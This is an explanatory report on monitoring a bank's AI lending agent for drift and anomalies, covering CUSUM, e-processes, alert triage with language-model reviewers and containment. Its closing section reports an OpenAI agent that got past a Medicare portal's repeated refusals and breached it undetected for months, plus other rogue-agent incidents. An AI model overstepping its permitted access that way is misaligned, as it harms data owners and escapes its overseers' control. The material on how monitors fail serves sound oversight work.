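The usual cut-offs treat an index below 0.1 as no important change, 0.1 to 0.25 as a moderate change, and more than 0.25 as a large one. They come from credit scoring, where analysts use the index to check whether current applicants still resemble the people whose records were used to build a scorecard. They are rules of thumb that aren't tied to a false alarm rate, and they work poorly for the lending agent. If the agent pulls twice as many credit reports for every applicant, the index barely reaches the moderate range. If it pulls a second report for only half of the applicants, the index is 0.03 and the mix counts as stable.

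The cut-offs also ignore the amount of data. If nothing has changed and the calls are independent, the index for $B$ categories still averages about

$$(B-1)\left(\frac{1}{n} + \frac{1}{m}\right),$$

where $n$ and $m$ are the numbers of calls in the two periods. With 50 calls in each, four tools give an average of 0.12, which is above the first cut-off through chance alone. With 40,000 calls in each, the average is 0.00015, and a value of 0.01 would be strong evidence of a change that the rule ignores. The bank would do better to calculate the index between many pairs of ordinary weeks and set its own threshold from the results. A tool that never appeared in the baseline needs a separate check, because its share of zero makes the formula infinite.

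### CUSUM: adding up small departures

The index compares two periods as wholes. A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, carries small departures forward from one observation to the next. The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* first converts each observation into a z-score $y_i$ and then keeps two running sums:

$$C_i^+ = \max(0,\; C_{i-1}^+ + y_i - k), \qquad C_i^- = \max(0,\; C_{i-1}^- - y_i - k).$$

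An alarm goes off when either sum exceeds a limit $h$. Subtracting the allowance $k$ at every step keeps ordinary variation from building up. *Statistical Process Control* (Bourazas, 2026) recommends setting $k$ to half the shift one wants to detect, which gives the fastest detection of that shift for a given rate of false alarms. The usual choice for a shift of one standard deviation is $k = 0.5$ and $h = 5$.

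The lending agent's hourly average of tool calls has a standard error of about 0.1, so the rise from 8 to 8.1 calls is a shift of about one standard deviation in that average. Suppose the next eight hourly z-scores are 1.2, 0.4, 1.9, 0.8, 1.5, 1.1, 1.6 and 0.9. The upper sum runs 0.7, 0.6, 2.0, 2.3, 3.3, 3.9, 5.0 and 5.4, and the alarm goes off in the eighth hour, even though no z-score came near 3. The chart also gives an estimate of the shift, which is $k$ plus the final sum divided by the number of hours since the sum was last zero. In this example, the estimate is $0.5 + 5.4/8$, or about 1.2 standard deviations.

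The chapter gives the average number of observations before an alarm:

| Shift, in standard deviations | 3-sigma chart | CUSUM | CUSUM with a head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarm) | 370 | 465 | 430 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 | 29 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 | 6 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 1.5 |

With one observation an hour, the CUSUM detects a shift of one standard deviation in 10 hours on average, compared with 44 for the 3-sigma chart. It also raises fewer false alarms, about one every 19 days instead of one every 15. The 3-sigma chart is slightly faster for large shifts, so many users run both. The head start starts both sums at $h/2$ instead of zero, which is useful just after a repair that may not have worked.

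The 3-sigma figures are easy to check. After a shift of one standard deviation, 2.275% of values exceed the upper limit and 0.003% fall below the lower one, so the average wait for an alarm is 1/0.02278, or 43.9 observations. JMP, a maker of statistics software, lists 43.96, which is the result without the lower limit. Its other figures match the textbook's.

These averages hold only if the baseline is correct, because an error in the baseline looks the same on the chart as a shift. If the bank's figure for the normal average is wrong by half a standard deviation, the CUSUM raises an alarm every 38 observations instead of every 465, even though the agent hasn't changed.

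The Page-Hinkley test, a close relative, usually replaces the known baseline with the running average of the data so far. This is convenient for a new agent, but the average, like a rolling baseline, can move with a slow drift, so the test may miss it.

### Why a repeated test loses its error rate

A test at the 5% level has a 5% false alarm rate if it is run once, at a time fixed in advance. A monitoring tool runs the test after every observation and raises an alarm at the first significant result. The chance of a false alarm therefore grows with each test, as it did with each of the 20 measures earlier. With 14 independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 51%. Tests on a rolling window share most of their data, so the chance grows more slowly, but it keeps growing as long as monitoring continues.

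Dividing the 5% among all the planned tests, as the bank could do with its 20 measures, requires an end date and makes each test less sensitive. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) calculates the loss of sensitivity for a model that answers 80% of questions correctly and a monitor that averages its last 20 answers. A single test has an 80% chance of detecting a drop of 24 percentage points. When 67 tests share the same 5%, the drop has to be 38 points for a test to have the same chance of detecting it.

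A CUSUM avoids the problem with a weaker guarantee. It controls the average time between false alarms, but it will still raise one if it runs long enough. A company that acts drastically on each alarm, for example by taking the agent offline, may prefer to limit the chance of ever having a false alarm.

### Betting against "nothing has changed"

An e-process provides such a limit. It works like the fortune of a gambler who starts with 1 unit of money and bets before each observation that the agent has changed. If the agent hasn't changed, the odds are fair and the gambler can't expect to profit. A large fortune is therefore evidence of change.

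Suppose the lending agent normally passes 20% of its cases to a person, and the bank wants to know if that share has risen. Let $x_i$ be 1 if the agent passes on case $i$ and 0 if it doesn't. Each case multiplies the gambler's wealth by

$$1 + \lambda\,(x_i - 0.2),$$

where $\lambda$ is the size of the bet. With $\lambda = 1$, the wealth is multiplied by 1.8 for a case passed on and by 0.8 for any other. At the normal rate the average multiplier is $0.2 \times 1.8 + 0.8 \times 0.8 = 1$, so the game is fair. Eight cases might go like this:

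| Case | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed on | yes | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Wealth | 1.8 | 1.4 | 2.6 | 4.7 | 3.7 | 6.7 | 12.1 | 21.8 |

Ville's inequality turns this wealth into an alarm. If $W_n$ is the wealth after $n$ observations and nothing has changed, then

$$P\left(W_n \ge \frac{1}{\alpha} \text{ for some } n\right) \le \alpha.$$

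For a 5% limit on false alarms, the threshold is 20, and the alarm goes off at the eighth case. The inequality holds because a gambler who stops on reaching 20 is still playing a fair game. If more than 5% of unchanged streams ever reached 20, the average wealth at stopping would be more than 1, which a fair game doesn't allow. The bank can therefore check the result after every case and stop whenever it likes without raising the false alarm rate above 5%.

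The size of the bet determines which changes the test can detect. If the true share rises to 40%, a bet of $\lambda = 1$ typically brings the wealth to 20 after about 30 cases. If the share rises only to 25%, that bet is too large and the wealth tends to shrink. With a bet of 0.3, the wealth would grow, but it would need about 400 cases to reach 20. Programs usually adjust the bet as data come in, and the inequality still holds as long as they set each bet before the next observation arrives.

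### Li's test for a changed grader

Li uses two sets of e-processes, one for the scores of live items and one for the grader itself. The second relies on an anchor set, which works like the 200 old letters:

1. People score a fixed set of items before monitoring starts. The main experiments use 200.
2. The grader scores the same items. Its average gap from the human scores becomes the baseline.
3. After every fifth live item, the current grader scores a randomly chosen anchor again.
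4. The e-processes bet that the gap has changed, with separate bets for a stricter and a more lenient grader.

The gap ranges from −1 to 1, so Li rescales it to between 0 and 1. If the grader starts marking each anchor 0.2 lower, the rescaled gap falls by 0.1, and a bet of $\lambda = 1$ multiplies the wealth by 1.1 with each anchor. With five grading criteria, two directions and an overall false-alarm limit of 10%, the threshold is $2 \times 5/0.1 = 100$. Reaching it takes 49 anchors, or 245 live items.

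A rule then combines the two alarms. If neither goes off, the verdict is "none". If the anchor alarm goes off first, or follows the live alarm within a set number of items (the guard window), the verdict is "judge". If the live alarm goes off and no anchor alarm follows within the window, the verdict is "system". A "system" verdict can mean a change in the agent, its inputs, or both, so the bank would still need the replayed applications to tell which.

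Li tested the method on two collections with human ratings, HelpSteer2 (answers from AI assistants) and TL;DR (summaries). Each condition had 60 test streams of 1,200 items, and any change came at item 300. To get a lenient grader, Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash. To get a strict one, he kept the model but gave it stricter instructions. The table gives the results for assistant answers first and summaries second.

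| Detector on the anchor scores | False alarms on unchanged streams | Lenient grader detected | Strict grader detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling z-test at 5% | 75%, 67% | 73%, 83% | 73%, 83% |
| Page-Hinkley | 8%, 3% | 8%, 40% | 65%, 100% |
| E-process | 3%, 3% | 97%, 83% | 97%, 100% |

The rolling z-test, which Li calls the industry default, ran up to 240 times per stream. On assistant answers, 16 of its 60 alarms came before the grader had changed, and the other 44 account for its 73% detection rate. Even at a stricter threshold of 3 sigma, 240 independent tests would produce a false alarm in 48% of unchanged streams, though overlapping windows would lower that figure.

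Page-Hinkley raised few false alarms after Li set its threshold on 60 unchanged streams, but it missed 92% of the lenient changes on assistant answers and 60% on summaries. The e-process needed no such calibration. It raised false alarms on 2 of 60 streams (3%), which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%, so the main evidence that its false alarm rate is low is the proof.

Detecting a change is easier than attributing it correctly. With the strict grader and a guard window of 50 items, the rule wrongly attributed the change to the system in 29 of 120 streams of assistant answers in which the grader had changed. A window of 300 items reduced these errors to 10, and on summaries it reduced them from 5 to none. However, the bank must wait longer before it can attribute a change to the system. Having too few anchors led to a higher error rate than using a short window. With 50 anchors,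 one scored after every 20 items, the rule wrongly attributed 48 of 60 simulated grader changes to the system.

When the agent and the grader both change, the verdict is "judge" by design, because scores from a changed grader aren't evidence about the agent. The bank would have to set a new baseline for the grader before it could check the agent. If the grader becomes more lenient, its higher scores could hide a real decline in the letters, and they can't trigger Li's live monitor, which checks only for falling scores.

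These streams came from evaluation datasets of single answers and summaries, without tool calls, and production logs from agents may behave differently. Every change in the streams was sudden. The wealth would also build up during a gradual change, but Li doesn't measure how long that would take.

The method is cheap enough for the bank to try. If the bank grades 10,000 letters a day, it needs 2,000 anchor scores, which cost about $3 at Li's prices. The human labels take more work, because people have to redo them when the bank's idea of a good letter changes, perhaps because of a new credit policy. The anchors also need to cover the bank's main types of applicant. Li pools all topics, so it would take longer to detect a grader that became stricter only about self-employed applicants.

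### Thresholds tuned on another model

Anchors can reveal that a model has changed, but alarm thresholds set for the old model may not suit the new one. Şenol tested this with 100-turn dialogues about budgets, stock levels and similar records, in which every question had an exact answer. Some dialogues included a change in inputs, with questions becoming harder partway through. Şenol developed detection rules on GPT-4o-mini and applied them unchanged to Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B.

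Neither rule transferred to Llama or Gemma. A CUSUM rule on accuracy detected the change within 33 turns in 6 of 18 dialogues for Llama and 1 of 18 for Gemma. A rule on logical coherence, which doesn't require the correct answers, signalled in 11 of 18 for Llama and 16 of 18 for Gemma, but it also gave false alarms in 6 and 3, respectively, of the 12 dialogues without a change. The models are old and the numbers small, but the result is consistent with Dubey's earlier finding that a monitor fitted to one model flagged most healthy runs of another. If the bank changes the lending agent's model, it should reset its thresholds as well as its baseline.

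Şenol also found that quality signals can look good while an agent is failing. When GPT-4o-mini kept the whole conversation in its context, its accuracy fell from 61% in the first five turns to 8% in the last twenty. The similarity between its repeated replies rose from 0.94 to 0.98, so it was giving wrong answers more consistently. The decline began in the first turns, even in the dialogues meant to serve as a baseline, whose questions never became harder.

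A single conversation also contains too little data. In Şenol's simulations, the detectors found a change reliably in one 100-turn dialogue only if accuracy dropped by about 50 percentage points. Pooling 18 dialogues reduced the required drop to 10 points. The bank can pool thousands of sessions, so it shouldn't try to detect drift within one.

Testing a threshold takes even more data than setting one. If a detector raises no false alarm in $n$ unchanged streams, its actual false alarm rate could still be as high as $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$ at 95% confidence. That limit is 22% for 12 streams, and it takes 59 streams to get below 5%. If each stream covers two weeks of lending, collecting 59 would take more than two years without a change. The bank could instead build artificial streams by resampling old sessions, or use a method with a proven limit on false alarms.

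### Monitoring text without choosing a measure first

All the methods so far need someone to decide in advance what to measure. For example, after a model update, the agent's refusal letters might stop giving the main reason for the refusal. Tool calls and token counts could still look normal, so the team could miss the change unless it was already checking the letters for that reason. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes this trade-off for text and images, where a narrow measure detects the change it was built for but misses others, while a broad one is slow to detect any change.

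Their solution is to let the program choose what to bet on as it goes. Before each new letter, it uses the earlier ones to learn a scoring rule that separates recent letters from older ones. When the letter arrives, the program computes the return $r_t$, which is the letter's score minus the average score of a calibration set of letters from before the monitoring began. It then updates its total wealth:

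$$M_t = (1 + M_{t-1})(1 + \lambda_t r_t).$$

The 1 inside the first bracket adds a unit of money at every step, which helps the method detect late changes faster. In the earlier example, a gambler who bets $\lambda = 1$ through 100 uneventful cases is typically left with about 0.002 units. A rise to 40% would then take about 90 cases to detect instead of 30. Adding money prevents this, but it also weakens the guarantee, because the wealth now grows by 1 per step on average even if nothing changes. As with a CUSUM, the guarantee is that the average wait for a false alarm is at least as many observations as the threshold. With a threshold of 1,000 and 10,000 letters a day, the bank could have ten false alarms a day. Reducing that to one a month would require a threshold of 300,000.

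Zhou and colleagues tested the method on restaurant reviews, bird photographs and clinical notes, with calibration sets of only 30 items. In the review test, the share of reviews that mentioned ambiance rose from 52% to 88%. The fastest practical monitor used yes-or-no questions proposed by a language model, which soon included whether a review mentioned the atmosphere. A fixed monitor given a description of the true change was slower because the description matched the real reviews poorly.

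The clinical notes are the closest of these examples to the bank's letters. An AI tool at the University of California, San Francisco, drafts notes that doctors edit, and the researchers compared notes from the 60 days before and after a known model update. All the adaptive monitors detected the update much faster than the fixed ones. Monitors that used embeddings were the fastest here, but the hospital's AI team found the language model's questions more useful, because they showed that doctors spent less effort restructuring drafts and cutting irrelevant text after the update. Such questions can pick out something that only accompanies the real cause, so a person still has to interpret them.

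### What each guarantee assumes

| Method | Guarantee | Assumptions | How they could fail at the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSI with the usual cut-offs | None | Enough data in both periods | A new agent with 50 calls |
| CUSUM with the textbook averages | Average time between false alarms | Known average and spread, independent and normal values | A baseline without a month-end rush |
| Page-Hinkley, as Li calibrated it | False alarm rate over streams of a set length | Future data resemble the calibration streams | A change of model |
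| Li's anchor e-process | Limit on the chance of ever having a false alarm | Human labels that stay valid, anchors drawn at random | A new credit policy |
| Zhou and colleagues' detector | Average time between false alarms, exact only for large calibration sets | Independent observations, calibration data from before any change | A calibration set with the fault already in it |

Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. Xie argues that it is hard to defend for deployed language models, because users adapt to earlier answers and tools create feedback. Li's anchor test mostly avoids this problem because it draws anchors at random, regardless of what applicants do. But the lending agent's live sessions may not be independent, since a refused applicant may try again with different figures and a broker may send many similar applications at once.

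Batches of similar sessions can cause many false alarms. If the 417 sessions in an average hour came in batches of ten identical ones, only about 42 would be independent, and the standard error of the average number of tool calls would be 0.31 instead of about 0.1. A limit intended to be at 3 sigma would be at 0.95 sigma, and about a third of normal hours would trigger an alarm. Real batches are less uniform than that. The bank can avoid most of the error by estimating the spread from the variation in the hourly averages instead of calculating it from the number of sessions.

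## How an anomaly becomes an alert and a response

When a detector's score exceeds a limit, a program or a person has to decide whether the anomaly deserves attention, who should look at it, and whether the agent may keep working in the meantime.

### One session from score to closure

In the couple's application described earlier, the agent pulled each person's credit report five times. The session ends at 10:42 with two anomalies, both caused by the repeated pulls. Its 15 tool calls cross the 3-sigma threshold, and the Markov model flags it because one credit report pull rarely follows another directly, and here that happened eight times.

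Suppose the credit bureau has just begun returning empty reports, and 39 more sessions develop the same fault over the next 20 minutes. Sending each anomaly separately would produce 80 notices. An observability tool that groups them by agent version, the tool called and hour raises one alert at 10:43 and adds sessions to it. The group is also easier to interpret than a single session, because 40 sessions with the same repeated call point to the bureau.

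A large anomaly can be harmless, as the five business partners' 16-call session was, so the bank shouldn't base severity on size. It should consider how many applicants the fault affects, whether personal data or money moved, and whether anyone can undo the result. This alert gets medium severity and goes to a reviewer who knows lending.

She opens the alert at 11:20. In the couple's session, the last request for each person returned a full credit report, so the decision was sound. In three other sessions, the agent gave up and scored the applicant without a report. She would have missed those three if the alert had listed only one example. She reopens the applications, records the fault as confirmed and closes the alert at 14:05. An engineer limits the agent to two credit reports per applicant and excludes that morning's data from the baseline.

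Grouping can also bring together signals that are too weak to matter alone. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, tested this in a simulated company network with 26 types of attack. Each person, device or service has a risk $r$ between 0 and 1, and a signal of weight $w$ raises it:

$$r \leftarrow 1 - (1 - r)(1 - w), \qquad w = \frac{s}{1 + f/10},$$

where $s$ is the signal's score and $f$ is the number of times its rule fires per day. Two signals of weight 0.5 give a risk of 0.75, just above Canale's alert limit of 0.7. A signal that scores 0.8 counts for only 0.08 if its rule fires 90 times a day. Compared with a milder discount, this one cut false alarms from 290 to 30 a day and still found 62% of the attacks.

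The discount would also hide the bank's consent violation, because it gives almost no weight to a rule that fires in a third of 10,000 sessions, however serious the breach. Written rules therefore need a separate way to trigger alerts.

Canale's analysts open "dossiers", each containing all the alerts on one person, device or service within 24 hours. If the bank grouped its alerts by agent, every alert of the day would land in the same dossier, so grouping by loan officer or applicant would be more useful.

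### What the alert record should hold

The record has to let someone who wasn't there repeat the reviewer's reasoning. For the alert above it might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Sessions | 40 trace identifiers, with application numbers |
| Detectors | Call counter 2.1 and Markov model 1.4, with the baseline approved on 1 September |
| Scores and thresholds | 3.5 against a limit of 3 for the couple's session, and so on |
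| Evidence | The repeated `pull_credit_report` spans and the bureau's own log |
| Severity and route | Medium, lending review, with the version of the routing rules |
| Automatic action | None |
| Times | First fault 10:42, alert 10:43, opened 11:20, closed 14:05 |
| Reviewer | A named employee |
| Decision and reason | Fault confirmed, three applications reopened |
| Follow-up | Limit of two reports per applicant, with the name of the person who approved it |

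If the detector's baseline keeps changing, the bank should save the baseline that applied at the time as well as the detector's version. In CloudWatch, which retrains its model continuously, this means saving the band of expected values. If a language model took part in the review, the bank should also save the model's answer. Canale found that Gemini 4 did not always repeat its verdicts, even with sampling randomness set to zero.

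Reviewers also change their minds, and the record should show when they do. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) describes a ledger for security alerts that suits this purpose. It holds the alert, the evidence, each proposed decision, the objections and the final decision in the order they occurred, and the system adds entries but never overwrites them. If the lending reviewer reopens the alert next week, her first decision stays in the record.

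### Why most alerts are false alarms

Suppose 10 of the bank's 10,000 daily sessions are bad, and a detector has 90% recall and a 1% false alarm rate. It catches 9 of the 10, but it also flags 1% of the 9,990 normal sessions, or about 100. Only 9 of the 109 alerts are real. In general, if a share $\pi$ of sessions is bad,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \times \text{recall}}{\pi \times \text{recall} + (1 - \pi) \times \text{false alarm rate}}.$$

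The normal sessions outnumber the bad ones by 999 to 1, so even a small error rate on them produces most of the alerts.

A second stage that examines only the flagged sessions can help. Suppose it has 90% recall and a 5% false alarm rate, and assume for now that its errors are independent of the first stage's.

| | Bad sessions | Normal sessions | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 10 | 9,990 | 0.1% |
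| Flagged by the first stage | 9 | 99.9 | 8% |
| Flagged by both | 8.1 | 5.0 | 62% |

Alerts fall from 109 to 13, and total recall falls from 90% to 81%. To reach the same precision with one stage at 90% recall, the bank would need a detector with a false alarm rate of about 0.055%, nearly 20 times lower.

The independence assumption matters mostly for precision. If each stage misses one of the ten bad sessions, 8 are flagged by both stages when the misses are different sessions and 9 when they are the same one, so total recall stays between 80% and 90%. But if the second stage ran on every session, it would flag about 500 normal ones, which could include all 100 of the first stage's false alarms. Precision would then be no better than with the first stage alone.

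The two stages will probably share some false alarms, because different detectors often flag the same unusual sessions. A language model might flag the business partners' 16 calls, just as a z-score does. If the second stage flagged 30 of the 100 false alarms, precision would be about 22%. The bank should therefore test the second stage on sessions that the first has already flagged.

Extra reviewers also help less when they miss the same attacks. Tsegai and colleagues gave 225 attack alerts to five systems built on the same model. If the systems' errors had been independent, their individual miss rates imply that about 9 attacks would have gotten past all five, but 26 did. Escalating every alert that at least one system escalated would have caught 88% of the attacks, but it would also have sent 14% of the benign alerts to people.

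### Language models as the second stage

A 90% recall for the second stage may be optimistic. Canale had language models review alerts in the simulated network, where the first stage had detected 39 attacks. The models could close an alert before a person saw it.

| Reviewer | Detected attacks left with no alert | False alarms per day |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 32.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 17 of 39 | 2.7 |
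| Flash-Lite with limits on what it may close | 11 of 39 | 7.3 |
| Gemini 4 | 12 of 39 | 3.3 |

Without the limits, the models removed about 90% of the false alarms but also 31% to 44% of the attacks. At those rates, the bank's remaining alerts would include 5 or 6 of its 10 bad sessions and about 10 false alarms, for a precision of 34% to 38%.

Under the limits, a model could close an alert only if it output a confidence score of at least 0.9 and the alert's risk was below 0.9. But a model's own confidence score is a weak safeguard. The small models that Canale fine-tuned for the job output 0.9 with every answer, so they always met the confidence requirement.

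Canale's recommended design relies less on the model. High-risk alerts go straight to analysts, and the model reviews only the rest. Over three simulated periods, this design detected 127 of 209 attacks, 102 of which went straight to analysts. Gemini 4, the reviewing model, cut false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day without dismissing any of the other 25 attacks. In three new simulations, it dismissed four attacks. The design detected only 17% of attacks whose types Canale had excluded from tuning, so the first stage was a bigger weakness than the model.

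Part of this safety came from duplicate alerts. Gemini 4 closed 109 alerts that contained signs of an attack, but in the first three simulations every one of those attacks had another alert that stayed open. A company loses this protection if it merges all the alerts on an incident before the model reads them. It could instead have the model review each alert separately and then group the ones left open for people, though this takes more model calls.

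Tsegai and colleagues examined how such reviews go wrong. Their systems, all built on GPT-4.1, could search a company's logs before closing or escalating each of 1,247 alerts. The best system missed 40.4% of the attack alerts. The systems often closed a case because a search found nothing. One dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches found nothing, compared with 30.3% when they found something. At the bank, a search for earlier complaints about an agent might return nothing because nobody logs complaints in that database.

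Asking a model to check its own work made its decisions less accurate overall. One self-checking system corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 right ones to wrong, and another corrected 25 but changed 132 right ones to wrong.

The researchers then built a system of four agents with separate roles. One plans the investigation and proposes a decision, a second runs the searches, a third challenges the proposal without seeing the private reasoning behind it, and a fourth, the judge, decides or asks for more evidence. To dismiss an alert, the judge needs either positive evidence that the activity was benign or an investigation thorough enough to justify closing the alert. On the same alerts, this system missed 3.1% of attacks and sent 18.4% of all alerts to people, a modest share given that 18% of the alerts were real attacks.

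The test was easier than the percentages suggest. Of the 225 attack alerts, 220 came from two rules about web-server errors, and neither rule produced any benign alerts in the sample. A filter that escalated alerts from those two rules and dismissed all others would have caught 97.8% of the attacks with no false alarms, slightly better than the new system. Writing that filter would have required knowing which alerts were attacks, but the new system's result is still weak evidence of how well it handles alerts that resemble normal activity.

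Other tests give much higher scores. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), GPT-5 judged 98 of 100 alerts correctly in one dataset and 34 of 35 in another. Half the alerts in the first dataset were attacks. The second had only five attacks, and GPT-5 found four of them, which is consistent with a true recall anywhere from about 28% to 99%. All these tests concern attacks on computer networks, so before a model may close lending alerts, the bank needs to test it on lending alerts that its own staff have already judged.

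### Google's staged detector

Google sells a product with this staged structure. Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes three layers:

1. Statistical and small machine-learning models pick out unusual sessions from the full traffic.
2. A reasoning stage reads the flagged sessions, gives a verdict and explains it in ordinary language.
3. A closer analysis examines single tool calls, their parameters and the state of the run.

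In the couple's session, the first layer might detect the 15 calls, the second might check whether a joint application explains them, and the third could find the ten credit reports and the empty results.

The detector covers five categories of threat, four of them from a list by OWASP, a non-profit that catalogues software security risks:

- Tool misuse, such as dangerous combinations of tools or altered parameters.
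- Abuse of identity and privilege, for example when one agent gets another to use its greater access.
- Cascading failures, including endless loops and retries that spread between agents.
- Rogue agents, which abandon their role or instructions.
- Resource exhaustion, meaning runaway use of computing power, tokens or network capacity.

The consent violation could count as a departure from instructions if the instructions mention consent. The bank's refusal of a good borrower because someone with the same name defaulted fits none of the categories.

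Google describes the feature as "near real-time", though Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Introduces Unique AI Agent Identities in New Gemini Enterprise Platform* says it works in real time. The analysis runs asynchronously, after the agent has sent its logs. This keeps the agent fast but means the detector can't hold back a decision letter. It sends its findings to Google's Security Command Center, where staff can follow up.

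Access is limited, and a company has to apply for it through a form. The agent must run on Google's Agent Runtime, use the Python version of its Agent Development Kit, and record the full text of prompts and responses. The logs must be stored in Google's US storage region, which could rule the product out for a bank that keeps applicants' data in Europe. Google automatically labels any agent that qualifies a "monitored agent", but no analysis runs until the company switches it on. Agents that don't qualify never appear in the list.

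The overview gives no recall, precision or false alarm rate. A customer would have to measure these, for instance by planting faulty sessions among normal ones.

### Routing and containment

AWS separates performance, behaviour and security alerts into three queues because each kind needs a different response. It warns that mixing the queues produces noise and slow responses, and that treating every anomaly as urgent leads people to ignore alerts.

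An alert can belong in more than one queue. If an agent requests ten credit reports for one couple, the cause could be a slow credit bureau, an error by the agent or someone collecting credit files. The bank could put ambiguous alerts in the stricter queue first and let a reviewer downgrade them, but this works only if there are few of them.

For serious anomalies, AWS recommends automatic containment in a fixed order:

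1. Save a snapshot of the agent's memory, active sessions and pending operations.
2. Revoke its credentials by attaching a policy that denies every action to the agent's role (the identity it uses on AWS). The role itself remains for investigators to examine.
3. Broadcast a quarantine notice, so that workflows that depend on the agent switch to a safe fallback.

The snapshot comes first because isolating the agent may destroy evidence in its memory, but the agent keeps working while the snapshot runs. If the snapshot takes two minutes, the lending agent starts about 14 more sessions. AWS also warns against stopping the agent's process without revoking its credentials, since the agent could then restart with the same permissions. Staff can quarantine or restore an agent by hand, and AWS advises requiring more than one person to approve a restoration.

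Automatic containment can do more damage than the anomaly. If each of the bank's 109 daily alerts shut down the whole lending agent, it would stop every 13 minutes on average, and about eleven of every twelve stoppages would be for nothing. Let $p$ be the chance that an alert is real, $H$ the harm that stopping prevents if it is, and $C$ the cost of stopping a healthy agent. Containment pays when

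$$pH > (1 - p)\,C.$$

At 8% precision, stopping is worthwhile only if the harm prevented by a correct stop is at least 11 times the harm caused by a needless one, but at 62% precision that ratio only has to exceed 0.6.

The bank can also reduce $C$ by stopping less of the agent's work. Shutting down the agent for an hour delays about 417 applications, while holding one letter for that long delays one. The bank could hold the letter on any serious alert, block `send_decision` for all sessions if many sessions show the same fault, and revoke all credentials only if someone may have taken control of the agent. The first two responses matter most because they can stop a letter before it is sent, and the bank can't recall it afterward.

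AWS's *Agentic security* also recommends containing some behaviour immediately and leaving other behaviour to human judgment. AWS notes that when someone has to isolate an agent by hand, it can keep misbehaving for hours first.

A milder response is to require an acknowledgement. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) describes a detector for unapproved agents on office computers that shows the user a notice they must acknowledge but blocks nothing. In the paper's tests, two rules based on behaviour alone flagged every harmless program designed to behave like an agent, so blocking on such rules would have stopped legitimate work. The lending agent could show the loan officer a similar notice before an unusual letter goes out. If the notices became frequent, officers would probably start acknowledging them without reading them.

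### Reviewers' time

If each alert takes ten minutes to review, 109 alerts a day take about 18 hours and 13 take a little over two. A small staff shortage is enough to cause long delays. If reviewers can handle 100 alerts a day and 109 arrive, the queue reaches 270 after a month, and a new alert waits nearly three days.

Canale therefore scores detectors by the share of attacks they find within ten false alarms a day. A set of fixed attack patterns found 73% of the attacks overall but almost none within that limit, because it raised 4,640 false alarms a day. One of the better designs found 62% of attacks within the limit, but only 32% when the simulated company grew tenfold. If the bank's business grows and its review team doesn't, the bank should expect to miss more attacks with the same detector.

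According to Techzine, the monitoring company Codenotary says that about 7% of the more than three million agent interactions it monitors each day, or roughly 210,000, trigger a detection. That figure combines security, compliance and operational detections, and it doesn't show how many were real problems. A 7% rate could mean that many agents misbehave or that the thresholds are too loose. At that rate, the bank's 80,000 daily tool calls would produce 5,600 detections a day, far too many to review one at a time.

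A reviewer's knowledge matters as much as the time they have for review. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, use the example of a bank whose agents handle new clients. Someone has to decide whether a flagged choice was defensible or discriminatory, and experience in sorting alerts doesn't qualify a person to do that. Srikumar and Nguyen also cite a 71% burnout rate among staff in security operations centres, where many alerts are false.

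One recommendation is to monitor high-stakes agents more heavily than, say, one that summarises meetings. Anthropic reduced the computing overhead of its safety classifiers from 23% to about 1% by running a light check on all traffic and a more compute-intensive one only on traffic the first check flags. People still have to review the alerts that remain.

Reviewers should spend some of their time checking alerts that the second stage has closed. In the worked example, it closes about 96 a day, and roughly one of them comes from a bad session. A reviewer who checked ten at random each day would find a wrongly closed alert about every 11 days, which is enough to estimate over several months how often the second stage makes this mistake. Random checks hardly work for sessions that no detector flagged, because only one of those 9,891 is bad and a sample of 100 has a 1% chance of including it.

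### Delay between the event and the response

A fault can do a lot of damage before anyone responds. Srikumar and Nguyen mention an internal agent at Meta that exposed sensitive data for two hours in March 2026 before the company caught it. The lending agent handles about 830 applications in that time.

The breach of an Australian government website by an OpenAI agent took much longer to come to light. Medicare is the country's public health insurance scheme, and Services Australia is the agency that runs it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in parliament:

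| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | An internal OpenAI agent, asked to research medical spending, breaks into Medicare's statistics portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's security staff see the email | 84 |
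| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability | 88 |

The portal held aggregated statistics. The agent retrieved non-public data, but OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

Neither OpenAI nor the Australian government detected the Medicare breach when it happened. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the site had repeatedly refused the agent's requests before the agent found a way around the blocks (Jose and Thomas, 2026, *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*). Those refusals were signs of trouble, and the government's investigation will examine why its systems missed the breach. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that it might have gone undiscovered without the company's email (Information Age, 2026, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*).

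OpenAI found it while searching old runs after its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that the search goes back to November 2025. It covers about 50 petabytes and costs more than $500,000 a day, according to Information Age. The old logs let OpenAI discover the problem, but too late to prevent it. At the bank, a fault that went unnoticed for 54 days would have affected up to 540,000 sessions.

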